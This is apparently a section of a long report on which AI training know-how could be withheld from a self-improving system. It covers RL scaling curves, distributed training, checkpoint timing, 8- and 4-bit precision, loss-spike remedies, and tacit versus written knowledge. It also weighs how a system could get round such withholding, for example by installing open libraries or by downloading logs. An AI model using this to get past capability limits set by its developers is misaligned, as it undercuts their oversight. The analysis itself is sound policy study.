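R₀ is the pass rate at the start, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two recipes both start at 30%, with s = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its start to its ceiling in 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 10,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the first recipe leads by 43% to 39%. After 100,000, it trails by 50% to 57%. A planner who compared the two at 4,000 GPU-hours and kept the leader would choose the recipe that does worse in the longer run.

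Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice. Small batches performed better than large ones early on but worse later, and letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The chips that generate answers and the chips that update the model run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

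Most of the best individual choices seemed to matter much less once they were combined into one recipe. Undoing any one of them usually left the ceiling about the same and only slowed training. Even the precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model with the rest of the recipe in place, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. This is a real example of the overlap problem described earlier.

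Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted its pass rate at 100,000 hours. On the mixture-of-experts model, they used 16,000 hours to make a good prediction of the result at 45,000. But these forecasts reach only two to three times beyond the data, and they come from the early part of the same run rather than from much smaller models. A planner therefore has to complete a good part of a long run before learning how it will end. The start of a run can also be misleading, so the team left roughly the first 1,500 hours out of its fits.

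Later work studies how to divide compute within and between stages of training. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method that collects more worked solutions for problems the model cannot yet solve, and uses reinforcement learning on a problem only once the model has some chance of solving it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses how to split a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Its test case is chess, where models first imitate human games and then improve through reinforcement learning. The paper treats the pretraining and post-training laws as incomplete because each takes the other stage as given. A formula covering both would be very useful to a self-improving system.

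### How scaling laws answer the four questions

| Item | Follows from shared mathematics? | Needed in an allowed field? | Cost of doing without it | Cost of finding it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods for fitting curves | Yes | Yes | Poor planning of every kind | None |
| The regularity in pretraining loss | The form does, but its reach is empirical | Yes, in parts of physics | About 2× if sizes are as wrong as Gopher's | A series of small runs |
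| Constants for one recipe | No | No | About 1.2× with another team's constants | Usually well under 1% of a large run |
| How to run the small experiments | Partly | Sometimes | Up to about 2×, through a misleading fit | A few hundred more small runs |
| The S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning | Yes, once there are data to fit | Rarely | Long runs wasted on weak recipes | A good part of one long run |
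| Which choices raise its ceiling | Mostly no | No | Large | Up to several hundred thousand GPU-hours |

Porian and colleagues recorded how much compute their experiments used, so the compute needed to refit a pretraining law from scratch can be estimated fairly well. One set of runs for the fit took 1.54 × 10²⁰ operations, and the search for good settings took 2.04 × 10²⁰. The total is less than 0.04% of a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about ten days.

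The compute required could be lower or much higher. Training 256 models at each of Lourie and colleagues' four smallest sizes, with 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods used nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ operations. If eight models were trained at each budget, it would have taken about 4 × 10²² operations, or 4% of the large run.

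Better statistics can reduce the compute needed to fit a scaling law. In *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) used Bayesian optimization, a standard method for choosing the next experiment from the results so far. With 10 to 100 times less compute, they came close to the law fitted on a full grid of runs. They simulated this on existing collections of runs, including the one from Ajroldi and colleagues, so they have yet to show the saving in a new project. With 1% of the grid's compute, the predicted loss at 10²⁵ operations differed from the full fit's by about 1% on average. Near Gopher's budget, a 1% difference in loss is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. The reduced-compute fit is therefore good enough for choosing a model's size but much less reliable for deciding whether a tenfold larger run is worthwhile.

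Pretraining laws are therefore poor candidates for withholding. The method and the regularity fail the test of principle because physicists and statisticians use both. The constants fail the test of meaning for any system that can train small models, since it could estimate them itself. Withholding the constants would mostly affect systems that cannot run experiments.

The findings about reinforcement learning are better candidates for withholding. Each of Khatri and colleagues' tests of the full recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours. A system with a single chip could refit a pretraining law in ten days, but it would need almost two years to run one of these tests.

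## Sorting distributed-training engineering

Even with a good recipe for architecture, data, optimizer and model size, engineers still have to run the training on real machines. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so they spread the work across thousands. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and training has to continue when some of them fail. Supercomputing centers worked on the same problems long before language models existed.

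### Why one chip is not enough

The paper *ZeRO* (2019) counts the memory that training with Adam takes. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the parameter as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise, 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 4 bytes for the running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for the running average of the squared gradient

That makes 16 bytes, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that count. Chips multiply 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, but rounding to 16 bits can erase small updates. In one common 16-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0001 to 1 changes nothing. The 32-bit copy lets such updates accumulate.

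A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 70 billion × 16 bytes, or about 1.1 terabytes. The chips that Meta used for its Llama 3 model hold 80 gigabytes each, so storing these numbers alone would take 14 chips. Training also has to keep activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. In *ZeRO*'s example, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters needs 60 gigabytes for them. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later cuts this to about 8 gigabytes but requires about a third more computation.

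Training a large model quickly takes far more chips than fitting it in memory does. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. At that rate, one chip with unlimited memory would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,384 chips.

### Ways to split a model

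In data parallelism, each worker (a chip or a group of chips) has a full copy of the model and receives a different share of the batch. Each worker computes a gradient from its share. The workers then average their gradients and make the same update, which keeps the copies identical.

Storing so many copies wastes memory, and *ZeRO* removes the duplication in three stages. A model with 7.5 billion parameters takes up 120 gigabytes on every chip under plain data parallelism. With 64 chips, the stages work like this:

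1. Each chip keeps the optimizer's numbers for only 1/64 of the parameters, updates those and sends the results to the others. Memory falls to 31.4 gigabytes per chip.
2. Each chip also keeps only the gradients it needs for its own updates, which brings memory down to 16.6 gigabytes.
3. The chips divide up the parameters too and fetch each layer's just before using them. Memory falls to 1.9 gigabytes, but the chips exchange 1.5 times as much data.

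Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across chips. If two chips each hold half the columns of a weight matrix, each can compute half the outputs. The chips have to combine results in every layer, so engineers usually keep it within one server, where connections are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its output to the next. The last chip sits idle until the first results reach it, so engineers cut the batch into pieces and feed them through one after another. With p chips and m pieces, idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time. For four chips, that is 25% with 12 pieces and about 6% with 48.

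Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for a model with 671 billion parameters. Each expert layer has one expert that processes every token and 256 others spread over 64 chips. The router picks eight of the 256 for each token.

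Large training runs combine several kinds of parallelism. For most of its pretraining, Llama 3 used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism (8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips) and reached 41% of the chips' theoretical top speed. Engineers can plan much of this on paper, and Meta built tools to estimate the memory use and speed of an arrangement before trying it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes a similar calculation. Sending a token to an expert, processing it there and returning it takes 3h bytes of traffic and 6hd operations, where h and d are the widths of the layer and the expert. That is 2d = 6,144 operations per byte. If a chip performs fewer operations than that in the time its connection carries one byte, all the communication can take place during computation.

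The optimizer can complicate the plan. Muon needs each gradient matrix whole, but *ZeRO* lets the software cut matrices anywhere. DeepSeek's engineers instead assigned whole matrices to chips, using a method for the knapsack problem, a textbook problem about packing items of different sizes. This typically increased memory use by less than 10%.

### Adding up the gradients

In data parallelism, every worker needs the sum of all the workers' gradients. The operation that computes and distributes this sum is called all-reduce, and it has long been part of MPI, the standard that supercomputer programs use to pass messages. The obvious method sends every gradient to one worker, which adds them and sends the result back to the others. With 64 workers and 140 gigabytes of gradients each (70 billion parameters at 2 bytes), that worker would receive 8.8 terabytes at every step.

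A ring spreads the load evenly among workers. Suppose four workers are arranged in a ring and each cuts its gradient into four equal pieces. In each round, every worker sends one piece to the next worker, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each worker holds the complete sum of one piece. Three more rounds pass the finished pieces around the ring. By the end, each worker has sent six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 times the size of its gradient.

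With n workers, each worker sends n − 1 pieces in each half of the operation, and each piece is 1/n of the data. The traffic per worker is therefore 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the data, which is always less than twice that size, no matter how many workers join. In the 64-worker example, each worker sends about 276 gigabytes. Sending that would take 5.5 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of the connections between DeepSeek-V3's servers.

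Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that no method can do better than their ring. Summing one number across n workers and giving everyone the result takes at least 2(n − 1) messages, so at least one worker must handle 2(n − 1)/n of them. They describe the ring as a combination of three existing ideas. One is to split the operation into an adding half and a sharing half, an idea that Rabenseifner (2004) in turn credits to earlier work. Slides by Rabenseifner compare the ring with other methods on a T3E supercomputer.

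### Saving work before the next failure

When a chip fails, ordinary training stops everywhere and restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer. Frequent saving wastes time on checkpoints, and infrequent saving wastes work when something breaks. If saving takes δ seconds, the interval between checkpoints is τ and failures come every M seconds on average, the share of time lost is roughly

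δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The second term assumes that a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. Setting the slope to zero gives τ = √(2δM), a rule Young published in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. For an IBM computer that failed every 14.72 hours and took 15 seconds to save a checkpoint, the best interval was 21 minutes.

Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.1 hours. Meta gives no single figure for how long a checkpoint took to save, so this estimate uses 30 seconds. (If every chip saved the maximum of 4 gigabytes and storage accepted 2 terabytes per second, saving would take 33 seconds.) The rule then gives an interval of √(2 × 30 × 11,135), or about 817 seconds, between checkpoints. Saving every 14 minutes would lose about 7% of the time, half to checkpoints and half to repeated work. Meta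 reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

The loss can be smaller because chips don't have to stop for the whole save. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), only the pause counts, and it typically lasts seconds while the rest of the save runs in the background for minutes. With a 3-second pause, the best interval between saves is about 4 minutes and the loss is 2.3%, provided that the background save finishes in time.

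Young's formula is also inaccurate when failures are very frequent. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, worked out a correction at Los Alamos National Laboratory. If a machine fails every 15 minutes and saving a checkpoint takes 5 minutes, Young's formula gives an interval of 12.2 minutes, but the best interval is about 9 minutes.

Language-model training is now close to that range. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's clusters of about 100,000 chips have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. With a 10-minute restart, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, go into training. Better checkpoint timing can't fix this, because the restart takes most of the lost time.

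Data parallelism trains multiple copies of the model, called replicas. When one fails, Meta's solution stops only that replica while the others keep training. When the failed replica is ready to rejoin, it copies the current model from the others while they work on the next step, then contributes a gradient of zero to the sum. Every replica then applies the same total gradient to the same model, so they all end the step with the same new model. This raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%.

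Some failures don't stop the run. On an earlier cluster, a faulty machine silently changed 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters to values above 10 million. The engineers found the machine by working out which server held those parameters. They traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to just seven machines, and some of the investigations took days.

Failure rates also depend on how well people run the cluster. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs with 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3's job with 16,000 chips. If failures grew in proportion to the number of chips, the larger job would have failed about 16 times as often, but it failed only about three times as often.

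### Rounding errors that training tolerates

Numerical analysts can calculate how large a rounding error will be, but engineers have to learn from training runs which errors will harm a language model. This knowledge is valuable because 8-bit arithmetic can in theory run twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range. In the format DeepSeek-V3 uses, the largest is 448 and the smallest positive one is about 0.002. If most values in a matrix are near 0.001 but one is 1,000, software has to scale down the whole matrix to make the largest value fit, and the small values then round to zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by scaling small groups of values separately, so that an outlier affects only the values in its own group.

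The chips' second problem was that they kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers moved the running total to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 products. A physicist who runs large simulations would recognize both problems and could probably work out both remedies.

Predicting which parts of a network need more precision is much harder. DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept higher precision for attention, normalization, the router and the first and last layers. It stored Adam's running averages in 16 bits without visible harm, but kept the precise copy of the parameters in 32 bits. Scaling activations in square blocks made training unstable, even though this works for weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company first tested 8-bit training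 on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. No openly released large model had used 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3.

Four-bit training allows only 16 different values, so it needs more help. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives NVIDIA's recipe, which the company tested on a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Two of its techniques are standard mathematics:

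- **Stochastic rounding** rounds 0.3 up to 1 with a probability of 30% and down to 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.3, whereas ordinary rounding would always give 0.
- **A Hadamard transform** mixes values by adding and subtracting them. It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which needs a much smaller range.

The recipe uses stochastic rounding only for gradients and applies the transform in only one of the matrix multiplications. It also keeps about 15% of the network in higher precision, mostly near the end. These choices come from experiments, and measurements in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) help explain them. The paper found the largest activation spikes consistently in the final layers. It also warns that stochastic rounding can destabilize training unless the transform evens out the gradients first.

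Small experiments don't settle such questions. According to *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), researchers have tried many promising methods only on small models and short runs. In the paper's own tests, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens, some layers still had to stay in higher precision.

Rounding affects communication too. Patarasuk and Yuan had warned that their ring adds numbers in a different order for different pieces of the data, which can matter when each sum is rounded. DeepSeek had a related problem with its V4 model. It sent the experts' gradients as 16-bit numbers to halve the traffic, but a ring would have rounded the total again at every stop. The engineers dropped the ring for these gradients and had each chip receive the separate contributions and add them in 32 bits.

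### Loss spikes and crowded experts

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Spikes were a serious problem for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, but not for Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers noticed that the spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make those values more extreme.

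DeepSeek found two remedies for the spikes. The first, Anticipatory Routing, chooses each token's experts using a slightly older version of the model, so the router and the rest of the network no longer change together. It slows training by about 20%, so the software turns it on only after a spike and turns it off again later. The second remedy caps certain values inside the experts at 10. Capping extreme values is obvious, and DeepSeek cites earlier examples, but routing with old parameters is much less so. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation for either remedy.

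DeepSeek-V3's method for balancing experts looks more like ordinary engineering. Balance matters more once experts sit on different chips, because all the chips have to wait for the busiest one. If one chip in 64 receives twice the average load, the expert layer takes about twice as long. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias added to each expert's score, rather than a strong penalty in the loss. After each step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

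The network also limits the choice of experts. Connections within DeepSeek-V3's servers are 3.2 times as fast as those between servers, so the router sends each token to at most four servers. A network engineer could suggest this limit, but finding out whether it makes the model worse requires a training run.

### Is this ordinary supercomputing?

A system built for climate or physics simulation would need to know much of this engineering anyway. A climate model divides the atmosphere among processors, which exchange values at their borders, add up totals such as energy and save checkpoints. The same machines can run simulations and train language models. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) applies *ZeRO*'s methods on Frontier, a supercomputer that scientists also use for simulations.

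Meta's engineers offer some evidence against the comparison. They found that training on 16,000 chips was more complex and more prone to failure than running their much larger clusters of ordinary processors, partly because a single failed chip can stop the whole job. But those clusters were probably running Meta's online services rather than simulations, and a tightly coupled simulation also has to stop when one part fails.

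A better reason to separate the two fields is that they tolerate different errors. When a server fails, a climate model can't leave out a region of the atmosphere for a few minutes, but language-model training can leave out a replica's share of the data because the remaining text still gives a useful gradient. Salpekar and colleagues had to test this on 256 chips and extrapolate to the full cluster. They found no significant effect on the final model, though the loss varied more during training. Scaling the learning rate by a square-root rule smoothed out the variation.

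The claim therefore holds for memory, parallelism, all-reduce and checkpoints, which make up most of the subject, but not for choosing which layers can use 8-bit or 4-bit precision or for fixing loss spikes.

### What to withhold from this group

Most of these techniques let chips do more operations per hour rather than reduce the number of operations in a training run, so the figures below are in chip time.

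| Item | Follows from shared mathematics or general computing? | Needed in an allowed field? | Cost of doing without it | Cost of finding it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory arithmetic and parallelism | Yes | Yes, except for the experts | Large models don't fit | Almost none |
| All-reduce | Yes | Yes | Slow communication | Almost none |
| Checkpoint rule | Yes | Yes | Several percent | None |
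| Training through failures | The method does, but its harmlessness is empirical | Rarely | About 1.8× at 100,000 chips | Small runs, then a very large cluster |
| Which parts can use 8 or 4 bits | No | No | Up to 2× for 8 bits | A few percent of a large run per test, or far more |
| Balancing experts across chips | Mostly | No | Idle chips | Low to moderate |
| Remedies for recurring loss spikes | Mostly no | No | Possibly a failed run | High if spikes appear only at scale |

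The low-precision recipes are good candidates for withholding because a system with one machine could not repeat the experiments behind them. The gain from 8 bits is at most twofold, though, or about five months of progress. Each of DeepSeek's 8-bit tests used a smaller network than the final model and about a trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, so it took less than 7% of the final run's compute. NVIDIA's 4-bit run was much larger than those tests, at about 7 × 10²³ operations.

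Withholding any of this knowledge is less effective if the system can install software. The free DeepSpeed library includes *ZeRO*, and DeepSeek has released its code for 8-bit multiplication and for exchanging data between experts. A system could benefit from these programs without knowing how they work, though it would have more trouble fixing them when a run went wrong.

The remedies for loss spikes are the best candidates for withholding, for the same reasons as the optimizer fixes for large runs. They are also easy to miss when filtering. Those in the DeepSeek-V4 report take up only a few paragraphs of a long document that is largely about systems engineering, and other fixes may appear only in published training logs. A builder who wants to keep the rest of such a report may find it simpler to limit the system's help with training infrastructure.

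## Separating written from unwritten know-how

Builders can delete DeepSeek's published remedies for loss spikes from a system's training data, but they have nothing to delete if an engineer at another company knows a better remedy and has never written it down. The effect of restricting text therefore depends on how much training know-how is written down and on whether the rest stays unwritten.

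### Kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who wrote that we can know more than we can tell. Cyclists, for example, keep their balance without being able to explain how.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. Collins had studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, and described the process as more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. Much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational tacit knowledge, which goes unstated for incidental reasons, such as secrecy or an expert not realizing what a learner needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge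 belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but can't judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is social.

Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way to make collective knowledge explicit by building incrementally on what we know now. In practice, all three usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with someone who has the knowledge.

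Training a model takes hardly any bodily skill, since engineers control the cluster by typing. Most of the unwritten know-how is probably relational, meaning that the people who have it could write it down. It stays unwritten because companies keep secrets and engineers leave out whatever seems too obvious, minor or embarrassing. A smaller part seems to be collective. Deciding that a bump in the loss is harmless, or that a gain on one benchmark makes up for a decline on another, resembles a baker's judgement of a loaf.

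Reading a loss curve doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Engineers learn to recognize what a curve shows by seeing many of them. This fits a category described on the blog Nintil, tacit skills that people can acquire from public material without a teacher. Chess is an example, because the board shows everything that happens. Training runs leave a similar record in their curves, settings and saved checkpoints. Nintil's hypothesis is that people would gain expertise faster if they could study a large library of examples with their context. A language model learns from this kind of library, so it might learn more from a hundred training logs than just the advice written in them.

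### What people have written down

Technical reports on models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Olmo 3 contain much of the know-how covered so far. Code repositories add exact settings that papers leave out, and their issue threads record users' problems and the fixes. Teachers and bloggers also explain this material, so a builder who removes a paper but keeps the blog post about it removes little of the know-how. In November 2026 alone, Raschka (2026) compared pretraining recipes with different learning rate schedules in *Blog and Notes* and reviewed ten model architectures released in October.

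Accounts of the training process itself are rarer. A Stanford group that set out to study how people develop language models found that existing projects focused on producing models rather than examining how they were made (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Some developers have since published logbooks. *Resources* (2024), part of the online handbook ML Engineering, lists six from training runs between 2021 and 2023. These include logbooks for Meta's OPT-175B, Tsinghua University's GLM-130B and two models from BigScience, an open research collaboration. The handbook describes such records as one of the best sources for dealing with instabilities and choosing hyperparameters.

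BigScience trained its main model, BLOOM, in public. According to BigScience (2022), the run began on 11 March 2022 on 416 chips of a French public supercomputer, and anyone could follow the training curves and download intermediate checkpoints. It also posted raw measurements from an earlier 104-billion-parameter experiment in *tr8-104B-logs*. Those files are formatted for plotting software and contain no commentary. Pretraining on them would probably teach a model little, but a system with tools could plot them.

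Fully open projects disclose more. Ai2 publishes the data, code and many of the ablations behind Olmo. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, plans its experiments in public issue threads, so there is a public record of the failed ones too. Other authors write for people about to train a model themselves. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is subtitled "the secrets to building world-class LLMs", and the company has a separate guide to training on large clusters.

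Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) collect "do-this-not-that" lessons from real runs on the laboratory's supercomputers. They are for people who know supercomputing but may be new to training language models at scale, which is some evidence that general computing knowledge isn't enough for that work.

### A failed run and its record

In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters meant to roughly match GPT-3. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced the release of all its notes on the work, including the full logbook. Lockwood writes in *OPT-175B* that the 114-page logbook documents the engineers on call, and estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

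*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) gives a shorter account of the main problems. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers took more than 100 machines out of service. The loss also diverged repeatedly, even though the team had largely copied GPT-3's published settings to reduce that risk.

The engineers noticed two other measurements that went wrong along with the loss. One was the loss scale, a number that software uses to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. OPT's 16-bit format can't represent positive numbers much below 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 would round to zero. Multiplying the loss by 1,024 makes every gradient 1,024 times larger, which brings this one into range, and the software divides the gradients by 1,024 before updating the model. If the enlarged gradients are too big for the format, the software typically skips the step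 and halves the scale. A scale that keeps falling means the gradients keep overflowing, and a scale below 1 means they would overflow even without being enlarged. The second measurement was the size of the activations in the network's last layer, which rose sharply.

The remedy that worked was to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank rather than growing without limit. They also tried other changes during the run:

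- Lowering the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 helped early in training.
- Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent made progress stall quickly, so they switched back.
- Resetting the loss scale rescued the run after some divergences but not others.
- Installing a newer version of Megatron, the software library they used, reduced the pressure on the activations and made training faster.

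An engineer who reads this account learns which measurements to watch, what to try first and which change not to bother with. That knowledge can save a lot of compute. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report, their 992 chips performed about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a full day, so a wrong guess that lost a day would waste 3% of the compute for the whole run.

The account does not identify the cause of the divergences, because the loss, the loss scale and the activations went wrong together. The engineers made all these changes to a single run, so nobody can tell which were necessary. Half of the rule for choosing a checkpoint concerns what the activations do after the restart, so an engineer has to guess, or restart and watch.

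In the table of OPT models, the peak learning rate falls or stays the same as models grow from 125 million parameters (0.0006) to 66 billion (0.00008), but it rises to 0.00012 for the 175-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this exception where they describe their settings, so a reader can't tell whether they had a good reason for the higher rate or whether it was a mistake they corrected by lowering the rate during training.

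### What is not public

Some know-how is written but private. In 2017, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a memo arguing that researchers should rely on larger models and more compute rather than clever designs. Roose reports in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* that OpenAI never published it, but that several early employees said it changed how they thought about AI. Roose quotes whole passages, so parts of the memo are now on the public web.

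A piece of know-how often exists in several forms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how AI companies could protect their techniques, gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' memory. Some valuable techniques are also very short, and participants in the study's workshop said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

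Much of what goes unwritten is probably failed experiments, since papers mostly report what worked. In a summer-school talk on building a large model that handles images and text, Sanh put the lessons and mistakes under the heading "The things we don't write in papers".

Sometimes even the experts don't know what made their method work. Nintil describes the case of Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons that American manufacturers tried to make again after several decades. They had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the project, but it still took years and millions of dollars. The process had depended on an impurity that nobody on the original team knew about. A training run can depend on a similar accident. OPT's activations behaved better after a software upgrade, and a team that happened to start with the newer version might never have learned that the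 older one was a problem.

Engineers also have to judge which small results will hold at scale. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a public text collection partly because they caused gradient spikes in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and had to assume that the same text would be risky in a model over 100 times as large. A talk on OPT-175B, announced by @Scale, lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments among its main topics. Google's engineers had a similar problem with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. According to HITY Workshop's *HITY Protocol*, they ran ablations on a 62-billion-parameter version, but these didn't show how to adapt the learning rate for the full model. The full run took about two months, which made debugging at that size costly.

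It is easy to misjudge what is public. Khatri and colleagues have published a scaling law for reinforcement learning, though companies may well have better ones. But in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told Amodei that no such law was publicly known. When Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for protecting "algorithmic secrets", Raschka pointed out in response how much the leading models benefit from publicly shared research.

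| Form of know-how | Examples | Effect of deleting public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings and code | Technical reports, repositories, issue threads, tutorials | Removes it, if the builders also find the retellings |
| Published accounts of training runs | OPT-175B logbook, BLOOM records, playbooks | Removes it, and the main documents are few enough to list |
| Raw public measurements | Loss curves, intermediate checkpoints | Little, because a system with internet access could download them |
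| Private documents | Internal memos, unpublished ablations | None, unless they have leaked |
| Unwritten knowledge | Judgement about scale, diagnosis of odd curves, forgotten failures | None |

### Does this make the restriction weak?

The last two rows of the table could support opposite conclusions about deleting documents. A skeptic could say that the best know-how was never in the corpus, so deletion removes only the less valuable part. A supporter could answer that an AI system already lacks the private and unwritten know-how, so deletion leaves it without the documented part as well.

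Suppose, using invented figures, that public know-how has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, that private and unwritten know-how together have a gain of 3, and that the two multiply. A company that has both needs 1 unit of compute for some result. An unrestricted model working alone, with only the public part, needs 3 units, and a restricted model needs 12. The supporter is right that the restricted model needs twelve times as much compute as the company, but the restriction accounts for only a factor of 4, because the model would have lacked the private and unwritten know-how in any case. A factor of 4 still equals about nine months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate, so the skeptic would be wrong to dismiss it.

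The effects of withholding the written and unwritten parts may not simply multiply, because public know-how can make the unwritten part easier to recover. A system that has learned from OPT to watch the last layer's activations will probably diagnose its own first divergence sooner, so withholding the account would set it back by more than the loss of the remedy alone. Experienced staff reduce the effect of withholding because they supply both parts themselves.

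DeepSeek's success is some evidence of how much unwritten know-how matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the company matched leading American models on several benchmarks, reportedly with a tenth of the training compute or less. It presumably had little access to its rivals' private know-how, so lacking that know-how can't be a lasting barrier to a developer with skilled engineers and plenty of chips. DeepSeek's experiments were expensive, though. Its figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and ablations, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Its engineers could also read everything others had published, which a restricted system could not, so their success doesn't show how quickly such a system could catch up.

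The supporter's argument works best for a system that has little compute and no expert help.

### Agents' logs as a new written source

The argument that unwritten know-how stays out of the corpus depends on it remaining unwritten. That was a reasonable assumption while people did all the work, because an engineer who investigates a strange loss curve may consider five explanations, rule out four and write down one line about the fifth.

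An AI agent doing the same job works mostly in text. It reads the measurements, proposes a cause, writes a command to test it and reads the result. The scaffold can save all of this, including the four explanations that failed. If the agent is about to restart a healthy run, a supervising engineer might tell it to ignore the spike because the loss always jumps when the data mixture changes. The log then contains what had been relational tacit knowledge, which the engineer may never have thought to put in a document.

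A company could then train its next model on such logs, for example by having it imitate the successful investigations or by turning old failures into practice problems for reinforcement learning. The new model would start with some of the experience that engineers used to pass on in conversation. How much it gained would depend on the quality of the judgement in the logs. Agents' own research judgement is still weak, so the engineers' corrections might be the most valuable part.

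Agents already do enough of this work to produce a great many logs. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and each version directly speeds up the development of the next. Neither statement shows that Anthropic trains models on records of the work. Cao (2025) argues in *Black Box Absorption* that companies running language models can absorb new ideas from their users' conversations and reuse them. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical and concerns inventors who lose control of their ideas, but an engineer's remarks to an agent could reach a later model the same way.

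Logs might also show how hard a piece of know-how is to rediscover. Nintil describes a proposal by Collins that followed a long struggle to reproduce Soviet measurements on sapphire. The trick involved greasing a thread with skin oil, and only some people's skin worked. Collins suggested that scientists routinely report how difficult an experiment had been. In his sample wording, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs of a day each, while later measurements take around 7 runs of two hours each. For training know-how, the time and number of runs before the first success would indicate how much experimentation it takes to rediscover an item. Agents' logs contain such counts automatically, so a developer could use them to decide what to withhold.

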